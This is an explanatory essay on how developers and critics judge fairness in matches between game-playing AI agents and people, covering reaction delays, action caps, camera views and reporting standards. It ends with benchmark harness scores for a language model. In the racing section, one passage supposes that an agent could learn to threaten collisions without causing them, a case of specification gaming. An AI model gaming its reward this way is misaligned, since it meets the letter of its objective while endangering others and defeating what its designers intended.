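The developers mainly adjusted the conditions in the first two rows. OpenAI lengthened its agent's reaction time, and DeepMind added a camera and lowered the action cap. Both companies moved further from human conditions in experience and compute as they improved their agents. OpenAI's return to a single courier was a partial exception because it let professionals rely on their experience of the normal game. DeepMind's anonymous online games were another because they may have spared people the pressure of knowingly facing a program.

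Canaan and colleagues point out that organisers of human sport also regulate bodies, through weight classes and bans on certain drugs, but treat knowledge, calculation and steady nerves as part of a player's skill. People may praise a person for calculating further ahead but call a machine unfair for doing the same.

The two sides can still be very unequal in the other rows. DeepMind (2019) reported that an early version of the December agent, trained only by imitating human games, beat StarCraft II's Elite bot 95% of the time. People also learn from replays, but watching the 971,000 that DeepMind used for the later version would take more than 18 years of nonstop viewing at ten minutes each.

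The computing power of a person and a program is hard to compare, even by energy use, because nobody can easily separate the energy a brain spends on the game from what it spends on everything else.

Canaan and colleagues' list has no separate entry for OpenAI's restricted hero pool, although the restriction suited the agent better than its opponents. They describe the list as incomplete, and one possible addition is whether the rules themselves favor one side.

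### Would the program have to be human?

To equalise the last two rows, developers would have to give a program the knowledge people pick up from ordinary life, such as that a cracked wall is likely to break, and emotions that affect its play. They could imitate nerves by adding random errors to its judgement in tense positions, but that would defeat the purpose of building a strong player.

Helping the person instead leads to absurd results. A chess program tries out moves in a simulated game, so organisers might give its opponent spare boards to do the same. By that reasoning, the opponent could also have the program's tables of opening moves and eventually the program itself, and then one algorithm would choose the moves for both sides. Banning the program's techniques has no obvious stopping point either, because critics can describe anything a computer does as mere calculation.

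People can define a fair match between a person and a program once they decide which advantages should not affect the game, though others may reject that decision. Only those advantages make a match unfair. Canaan and colleagues are right that a person and a program cannot be equal in every respect, but by their own starting definition, a fair match doesn't require that. Two professionals also differ in practice, knowledge and nerves, and nobody calls their match unfair for that reason.

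The argument is stronger against its main target, the idea that winning a game shows human-level intelligence. Even a fair match would not support that conclusion. People expect the world's best Go player to manage on a board of a different size, but a program may need more training to do so. OpenAI Five likewise needed more training for each new hero.

Canaan and colleagues still see some value in partly fair matches. They observe that after a program first succeeds at a game, researchers usually develop versions that need less human expertise, data or speed. For example, DeepMind's first AlphaGo learned partly from human games, while its successor AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from self-play.

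Partial fairness also helps to explain results, because each added limit removes one possible explanation. If an agent wins with a camera view, its victory cannot be due to seeing the whole map in detail, even if it still has other advantages, such as 200 years of practice. But inequalities in opposite directions don't necessarily cancel out. A program's lack of common sense is a disadvantage, and nobody knows how many extra commands per second would make up for it.

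### Preserving the essence of the game

Stone, Quinlan and Hester considered the problem for football in *The Essence of Soccer, Can Robots Play Too?* (2010), because they hoped that robots would eventually challenge human players. According to Canaan and colleagues, the three wanted rules that would preserve the essence of the game. For example, a robot should not run much faster than a person, and robots should communicate only through sounds that people can hear. If robots won under these rules, most people would agree that they had won at football rather than a game that only looked like it.

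In its criticism of AlphaStar, The Escapist imagined a child beating Serena Williams at tennis when Williams was wearing skis and playing against five children. The win would still be impressive, but the headline "Child Beats Best Tennis Player in the World" would leave out too much.

David Choi of DeepMind cared about fairness for a related reason, because he regarded it as a proxy for studying the right problem. He noted that if chess programs had a microsecond per game, developers would compete to write efficient code, and the programs would have little time to plan.

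Under Stone and colleagues' standard, OpenAI would probably have had to remove the link that let its five networks share parts of their internal summaries, since human teammates have to speak or type. AlphaStar's control of three groups of Stalkers at once looks similar to the football robot that runs too fast. But developers can't use the standard to decide whether Dota 2 with 17 heroes is still Dota 2, or how much speed is a legitimate part of StarCraft, where fast unit control is part of a professional's skill.

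### Pixels, a mouse and a keyboard

Matthew Gault proposed that OpenAI Five learn from the picture on the screen, which would spare developers from having to anticipate every human limit. An agent that saw only the screen would no longer receive the health of its own off-screen units. If it also had to use a mouse, it could not select units from a list. Learning from the screen was technically possible in StarCraft II. A participant in the forum discussion *AlphaStar reaches GM in all three races* (2019) pointed out that the game's programming interface also offers raw pixels, which AlphaStar did not use.

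A program that used a screen and a mouse would still have some advantages over a person. Human vision is less sharp away from the centre of gaze, while a program can read every part of the screen equally well. A virtual mouse can also jump to its target instantly and never miss, unless developers limit its speed and accuracy. To set those limits, they would again have to choose numbers to represent human ability.

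One commenter on Korzekwa's article expected that an agent with a mouse, a keyboard and human motor control would still make largely the same "inhuman" moves, because its real advantage is fast calculation. If so, people would still disagree about whether faster calculation is an unfair advantage or simply better play, even if the agent had to use a mouse.

Canaan and colleagues object to the idea that a program must play from pixels for its results to be taken seriously. Researchers would have to solve most of computer vision before they could make meaningful progress on games, although people don't usually think of recognising patterns of pixels as expert play. Taken further, the same demand would require a robot arm to press the keys. They would rather researchers first published results using convenient data, then tried to repeat them with less favourable data.

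### Limits clearly below human ability

Some people in the AlphaStar debate thought that DeepMind should set the cap clearly below human speed instead of trying to match it. A laboratory test of clicking speed would not give the right number for a match, because a player in a battle has to notice which unit is in danger before clicking, and it is hard to separate the time spent noticing from the time spent clicking. Developers don't need an exact number if the cap is so low that good players plainly exceed it, and an agent that still wins under such a cap cannot have won by issuing more commands.

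The lowest combat peak Korzekwa reports for a winning professional, 215 APM, gives a rough idea of how much this would have weakened AlphaStar. That is 18 actions in five seconds, or six commands if StarCraft II's counter counts each of the agent's commands as three actions. By DeepMind's ratings, an agent limited to about five commands would still win about 38% of games against one with the published cap of 22. A much stricter cap would therefore probably not have severely weakened the agent, at least against other programs.

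A win under a very low cap would be strong evidence of good decisions, but a loss would be harder to interpret because the cap might have caused it. The standard also works best for advantages that developers can count. An agent with a low cap could still benefit from perfect precision or knowing the health of all its units.

### Limits that produce interesting play

Viewers who want to see new strategies may care more about how an agent plays under its limits than about whether those limits resemble a person's. One proposal was to drop AlphaStar's other limits and delay all its commands by 400 to 500 milliseconds. DeepMind would have had only one number to choose, and the agent would have had to predict how a fight would develop instead of relying on last-moment rescues.

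AlphaStar's results give some reason to doubt that a delay would be enough to make a match fair. The December agents had an average delay of 350 milliseconds, though it could be shorter in a fight, and still beat MaNa with precise control of Stalkers. A longer delay would make such control harder, but it would not stop an agent from giving 50 accurate commands in a burst.

People also disagree about which play is interesting. Players of the original StarCraft used many bugs, and some critics of this standard thought it inconsistent to forbid a program from finding its own tricks. Limits do help players, who can only copy strategies they are fast enough to carry out. MaNa could copy AlphaStar's habit of building extra workers, but not its Stalker control. But limits chosen to make a match enjoyable may favour either side, so the result would not show who is the better player.

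### Letting the agent use its advantages

Haomiao Huang defended AlphaStar's unit control in a 2019 article whose title described the agent's strategies as possibly bad for StarCraft II but great for AI. Canaan and colleagues summarise his argument: DeepMind's research is meant to produce techniques for complex practical problems, so it is good that the agent found a strategy that made such full use of its advantages. They agree that acting very often, or on more information than a person could process, may be extremely desirable outside games. For example, an engineer would not slow down a program that balances a power grid just because a human operator could not keep up.

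Huang's argument largely settles the dispute over click bursts for someone who only wants to know whether a learning method works, but it leaves open whether AlphaStar made better decisions than MaNa.

Limits may also help the research that Huang wanted to support. Vinyals and colleagues note that the superhuman abilities of earlier StarCraft bots "invalidate certain strategies", which leaves fewer strategic problems for an agent to solve. Their cap experiments also suggested that looser caps lead agents to neglect strategy. If so, an agent allowed to play at full speed may be a worse test of methods for solving other problems.

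### Reporting conditions instead of certifying fairness

Volz and Naujoks (2020), in *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards*, propose that researchers describe their tests in a standard form, without having to prove that a match was fair. They consider victories over professionals impressive, but find it hard to draw general conclusions from them about a method's strengths and weaknesses. Their guidelines ask for three kinds of information:

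- The problem, including the task, how the game measures success, what the agent can observe and do, and any constraints such as a maximum response time.
- The solution, including its hardware, computation, complexity and any human knowledge that its developers built in.
- The measurement, including the opponents, the variety of maps or games, the number of trials and the statistical significance of the results.

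If DeepMind had followed such guidelines in January 2019, it would have published the action cap alongside its claim about better decisions, instead of disclosing the cap in a question session the next day. OpenAI would have had to list its scripts for buying items and steering the courier as built-in human knowledge.

Disclosure would settle arguments about what the conditions were, but readers would still have to judge whether they were fair. Knowing that an agent could issue 50 commands in five seconds is not much help unless readers also know how many a person can issue in a fight, which Korzekwa had to measure himself. Volz and Naujoks acknowledge that they have no complete list of the abilities games test, and that cognitive scientists do not agree on how to classify such tasks. Their guidelines leave out whether an agent plays believably, because that is hard to measure automatically.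 Many viewers objected to AlphaStar because its play did not seem believable.

Vinyals and colleagues had already done much of what the guidelines recommend. They acknowledged that no notion of fairness is universally accepted, described AlphaStar's camera, speed limit and delays, and tested the effects of the camera and speed limit. In its public announcement of the same results, DeepMind (2019) said more simply that AlphaStar had "the same kind of constraints that humans play under". That describes the camera and speed limit reasonably well, but not the agent's precision, practice or computing power.

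Developers could also state exactly what a match is supposed to show. If DeepMind had said before the December games that it was testing whether AlphaStar made better decisions than a professional at the same speed, the cap of 50 commands would have been an obvious thing to check, and it would have failed that check.

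## What limits have later contests set?

DeepMind, NCSOFT and Sony have each tested a game-playing agent with a reaction delay close to a person's. The earliest test was in 2018, before the public knew about AlphaStar's matches, so not all of the tests can be responses to the dispute over those matches. The companies differed more in their other limits and in how carefully they checked the delay's effects.

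### Quake III with a quarter-second delay

DeepMind's agents played Capture the Flag in Quake III Arena, a first-person shooting game. Two teams have five minutes to carry each other's flag home as often as they can. Players can "tag" opponents with a shot, which sends them back to their base and makes them drop any flag they are carrying.

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues gave their agents only the screen image, the points scored and an emulated gamepad. This is close to what Matthew Gault wanted for OpenAI Five. The image was coarse, at 84 by 84 pixels, and the agents could act 15 times a second.

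In a tournament with 40 people who had experience of such games, the agents won more often than the people did. They were also much quicker and more accurate:

| Measurement | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from an opponent's appearance to an attempted tag | 258 ms | 559 ms |
| Average time from an opponent's appearance to a successful tag | 233 ms | 627 ms |
| Shots that hit | 80% | 48% |
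| Tags from more than five map units away | 0.5% | 17% |

The agents therefore kept their advantage in speed and aim even though they played from the screen, except at long range, where the low-resolution picture probably hurt them.

The researchers then weakened the agents without retraining them and had them play the game's scripted bots. Agents with accuracy similar to people's were still more likely to win than people were, although their average margin in flags was about the same. Slowing their successful tags to an average of 375 milliseconds made no difference, and at 448 milliseconds they still won 85% of games. But human opponents might have made more use of the extra time than the bots did.

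In *Capture the Flag*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) trained new agents that received everything 267 milliseconds late, then played them against people. Intermediate players won 12% of their games, strong players 21%, and testers looking for weaknesses 30%. The delayed agents tagged opponents about as often as people did but captured, picked up and recovered more flags.

The test is good evidence that the agents did not depend on fast reactions, because the researchers trained the agents under the limit, tested them against people, and checked whether they still had the advantage the limit was meant to remove. However, the researchers compared the number of tags, not the share of shots that hit, so the delayed agents may still have aimed better.

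This kind of test requires retraining an agent, which Korzekwa could not do with only replays. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced an open-source system for league training in StarCraft II, which in principle lets outsiders train agents under different action caps.

Delays can also reduce an agent's performance much more than they did in Quake. *At Human Speed* (2018) reports that agents for the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee and several Atari games performed drastically worse as the delay grew. The researchers then designed an agent that predicts what will happen during the delay, and with human-like reactions it could challenge world-class Melee players. A weak result under a delay may therefore mean only that the developers have not yet found a good way to train an agent for it.

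The Quake agents had another weakness that the delay test did not address. In the 2018 study, two professional games testers played the original agents repeatedly on one complicated map and were winning consistently after six hours. They had drawn a diagram of the agents' usual routes, and they talked to each other constantly so that they could carry flags home by other paths. On maps that changed every game, they won only 25% of games. In the main tournament, people could not talk to their teammates. The agents had no private channel either, but the rule took away something that helped people win.

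### Blade & Soul and the player who needs a rest

The South Korean company NCSOFT built agents for one-against-one duels in its online game Blade & Soul. In *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Oh, Rho and colleagues (2019) considered reaction time the most important factor when people play a fighting game against a program. They delayed the agents' decisions by an average of 230 milliseconds to match the average reaction time of professional Blade & Soul players.

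They also limited the choice of characters. Both sides played the Destroyer, a close-range fighter, because some of the game's 11 classes have an advantage over others. Both also had the same set of skills, the one most users chose. Like OpenAI Five's identical line-ups in June 2018, this treated both sides equally but removed a choice that players normally make.

NCSOFT trained three agents with different styles by changing their rewards. The aggressive agent lost more points the longer a fight lasted and for keeping its distance. Two former world champions tested the agents, playing as many games as they liked against each. Three other professionals then played the agents at the 2018 world championship. The table lists the agents' wins first.

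| Agent | Private test | World championship event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 9–1 | 2–0 | 11–1 |
| Balanced | 4–5 | 1–2 | 5–7 |
| Defensive | 5–3 | 0–2 | 5–5 |
| All three | 18–9 | 3–4 | 21–13 |

Oh and colleagues report an overall win rate of 62%, but the private test raised that figure, and the agents lost four of the seven games at the event. The difference between styles is more informative because all three agents had the same delay. In interviews after the private test, the researchers learned that people often need short breaks between exchanges of blows, and the aggressive agent never gave them any.

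The delay made the agent respond to a single attack about as slowly as a professional. It did not account for fatigue, which Canaan and colleagues list as a dimension of fairness. A professional may react in 230 milliseconds at the start of a fight and more slowly after a minute of continuous attacks, while the agent's delay stays the same. Twelve games are too few to measure the effect, and the aggressive style may have been better regardless of fatigue. Forcing a tired opponent into mistakes is also an ordinary tactic in human matches. But if NCSOFT wanted to remove the advantage of never tiring, it would have needed another rule, such as a delay that grows during long exchanges.

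The right length for a delay also depends on the game's timing. *FootsiesGym* (2026), which presents a simple fighting game as a test for agents, explains this with two numbers for each attack. "Startup" is the time before the attack can land, during which an opponent can block. "Recovery" is the time afterwards, during which an opponent can punish a miss. Depending on the delay, an agent can always, sometimes or never respond within each period.

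Suppose an attack takes 15 frames to land. An agent with a 12-frame delay can react and block, but one with a 16-frame delay has to guess. That four-frame difference changes what the fight tests, whereas increasing the delay from 4 frames to 8 would change very little. Oh and colleagues based their delay on professionals' reaction times. They would also have needed to compare it with the startup of each skill to know how it affected the fights.

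### Gran Turismo Sophy's delays

Sony's agent Gran Turismo Sophy races in the PlayStation simulator Gran Turismo. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) presented it as a test of making real-time decisions around people. According to a Verge report on the paper, Sophy could change its controls only 10 times a second, while a person could in theory do so 60 times. As a result, people sometimes drove more smoothly at high speed.

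Sophy reacted in 23 to 30 milliseconds, compared with an estimated 200 to 250 for top athletes. The researchers therefore trained versions with delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds. All three still set superhuman lap times.

Testing several delays was better than choosing one, because anyone who thought 100 milliseconds too generous could look at the result for 250. But lap times are a favourable test for an agent with delayed reactions. The track does not change between laps, so a driver can plan for a corner long before reaching it. Reactions matter more in a race, where the car ahead may brake unexpectedly, and lap times do not measure how well an agent copes with that.

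Even with the delays, Sophy also had better information than a person has. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) compares Sophy with an agent that drove without precise data about the track far ahead. The two followed similar paths, but the second agent lost time to Sophy mostly in curves. The researchers took this as a hint that Sophy's data let it approach corners at a better speed.

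In *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025), a later agent that also relied on vision matched or beat Sophy in two of the three races and reached the level of a human champion in all three. An agent could therefore race at that level without Sophy's data, though the researchers attributed part of its lead over the champion on one track to its near-perfect driving line.

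### Turning racing etiquette into penalties

Racing drivers also have to be fair to one another, and much of what they consider fair depends on circumstances. A light touch in a crowded corner may be acceptable, while pushing someone off the road is not. Neither a delay nor a limit on control inputs ensures fair driving.

Sony built etiquette into Sophy's reward. According to Inverse, the agent gained points for passing another car and lost them when another car passed it. It also lost points for any contact, and more for contact that officials would probably consider unacceptable. Penalizing all contact avoided the need to decide who was at fault, but it meant Sophy could lose points for being hit. In principle, this could make an agent too timid, and an opponent who noticed could drive at it to make it give way.

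Later researchers still found sportsmanship hard to measure. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) notes that developers typically use expert human judges for agents they plan to release. To compare many agents automatically, the researchers instead measured how long each agent spent touching other cars and how long it spent off the track. If either total was too high, they placed the agent last.

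The researchers set those thresholds by training five versions of Sophy and taking the worst total for each measure. All five versions therefore passed by definition, which the researchers acknowledged as a bias in Sophy's favour. The passing standard also depended on how an existing agent drove rather than on what human drivers would accept.

The third race in the 2025 vision study, at Sarthe, shows that the choice of threshold matters. The agent beat most of the champion's results but spent more time in contact with other cars. It was still acceptable by the researchers' standard, because they had picked a version with less contact than the worst human performance they had observed.

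Contact time can also miss unfair driving. *Fair Play in the Fast Lane* (2025) gives the example of a driver who cuts in front of an attacker to force them to brake or risk a collision. If the attacker brakes in time, the cars never touch and the contact time is zero. An agent with a strong enough incentive to win could learn to threaten collisions without causing them, which would be a clear case of specification gaming.

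*Fair Play in the Fast Lane* builds such rules into the planning method itself and compares simulated races with and without them, counting violations as well as successful overtakes. Counting violations can catch a dangerous manoeuvre that ends without contact, but only if someone has written a rule against it.

### The Grok 5 challenge to T1

In November 2025, Elon Musk proposed a match with much broader limits. He challenged T1, the reigning League of Legends world champions, to play Grok 5, a planned model from his company xAI. League of Legends is a five-against-five game similar to Dota 2.

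According to International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker*, Grok 5 would see the game only through a camera pointed at a monitor, with vision no better than 20/20, and would react and click no faster than a professional player. T1, the team of star player Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, replied that it was ready.

Faker said in December 2025 that AI might already have beaten humans at chess, but that he believed T1 could win. He thought the game's fog of war, teamwork and psychology would favour people. No match date had been confirmed by April 2026, and xAI had not confirmed rumours that it owned unusually successful accounts on the Korean server.

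The camera rule would remove the advantage that critics of OpenAI Five complained about most, since Grok 5 would not receive the game state as a list of values. Announcing the restrictions early also lets players object to them before the match, which MaNa had no useful chance to do.

But the announced rules leave several things open:

- **Bursts.** "No faster than a professional" could refer to an average over a match or to a few seconds. It could also mean the speed of idle clicking or the speed of useful actions in a fight.
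- **Aim.** It is unclear whether Grok 5 would have to move a physical mouse, or whether its clicks would ever miss.
- **Field of view.** The camera might be equally sharp across the whole monitor, which a person's vision is not.
- **Communication.** T1's five players have to talk to one another. Five copies of Grok could exchange data directly, or one copy could control the whole team.

Communication may matter most, because five characters could combine their attacks as precisely as OpenAI Five's heroes did even if each reacted no faster than a person. The organisers could let the copies communicate only through spoken messages that take as long to deliver as a person's.

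### Two scores for the same model

In September 2026, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on the same test, depending on the software that connected it to the task. This software, called a harness, determines what a model receives at each step, what it can do and what it remembers.

The test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so they still fit. "Reasoning effort" in the table sets how much a model reasons before it answers.

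| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column, but they come from different effort settings. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the difference is 36 percentage points. Astra also scored far higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning effort.

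Five weeks before the launch, OpenAI had explained why this might happen. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move. The model could see its past moves and short notes but had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the model also began to lose the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

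As in StarCraft II, the same trained system can perform very differently through two interfaces, so each score depends on the interface as well as the system. DeepMind's imitation agent won more StarCraft II games when it did not have to use a camera.

The comparison with AlphaStar fails in other respects. ARC-AGI-3 is turn-based and has no opponent, so fast reactions and accurate clicking cannot raise the score. The adapter mainly lets a model remember its earlier thinking, which a person playing the same puzzle does without help. It therefore gave Astra something closer to a human ability, whereas seeing the whole StarCraft map gave AlphaStar an ability that people lack. Neither harness reproduces the human conditions exactly, since ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad for notes.

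ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and believes a future system with general human-level ability should succeed under them. OpenAI prefers the settings its own products use. Researchers comparing companies' models may care more about the Standard result, while customers choosing a product may care more about the result with OpenAI's settings.

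ARC Prize published both sets of scores on the day Astra launched and plans to label the harness in future results. Volz and Naujoks recommended this kind of reporting for games, but it did not prevent confusion here. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cited the 99.9% score to claim that the model "saturates" the test. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people then compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, and The Next Web admitted that its own launch coverage had made the same mistake.
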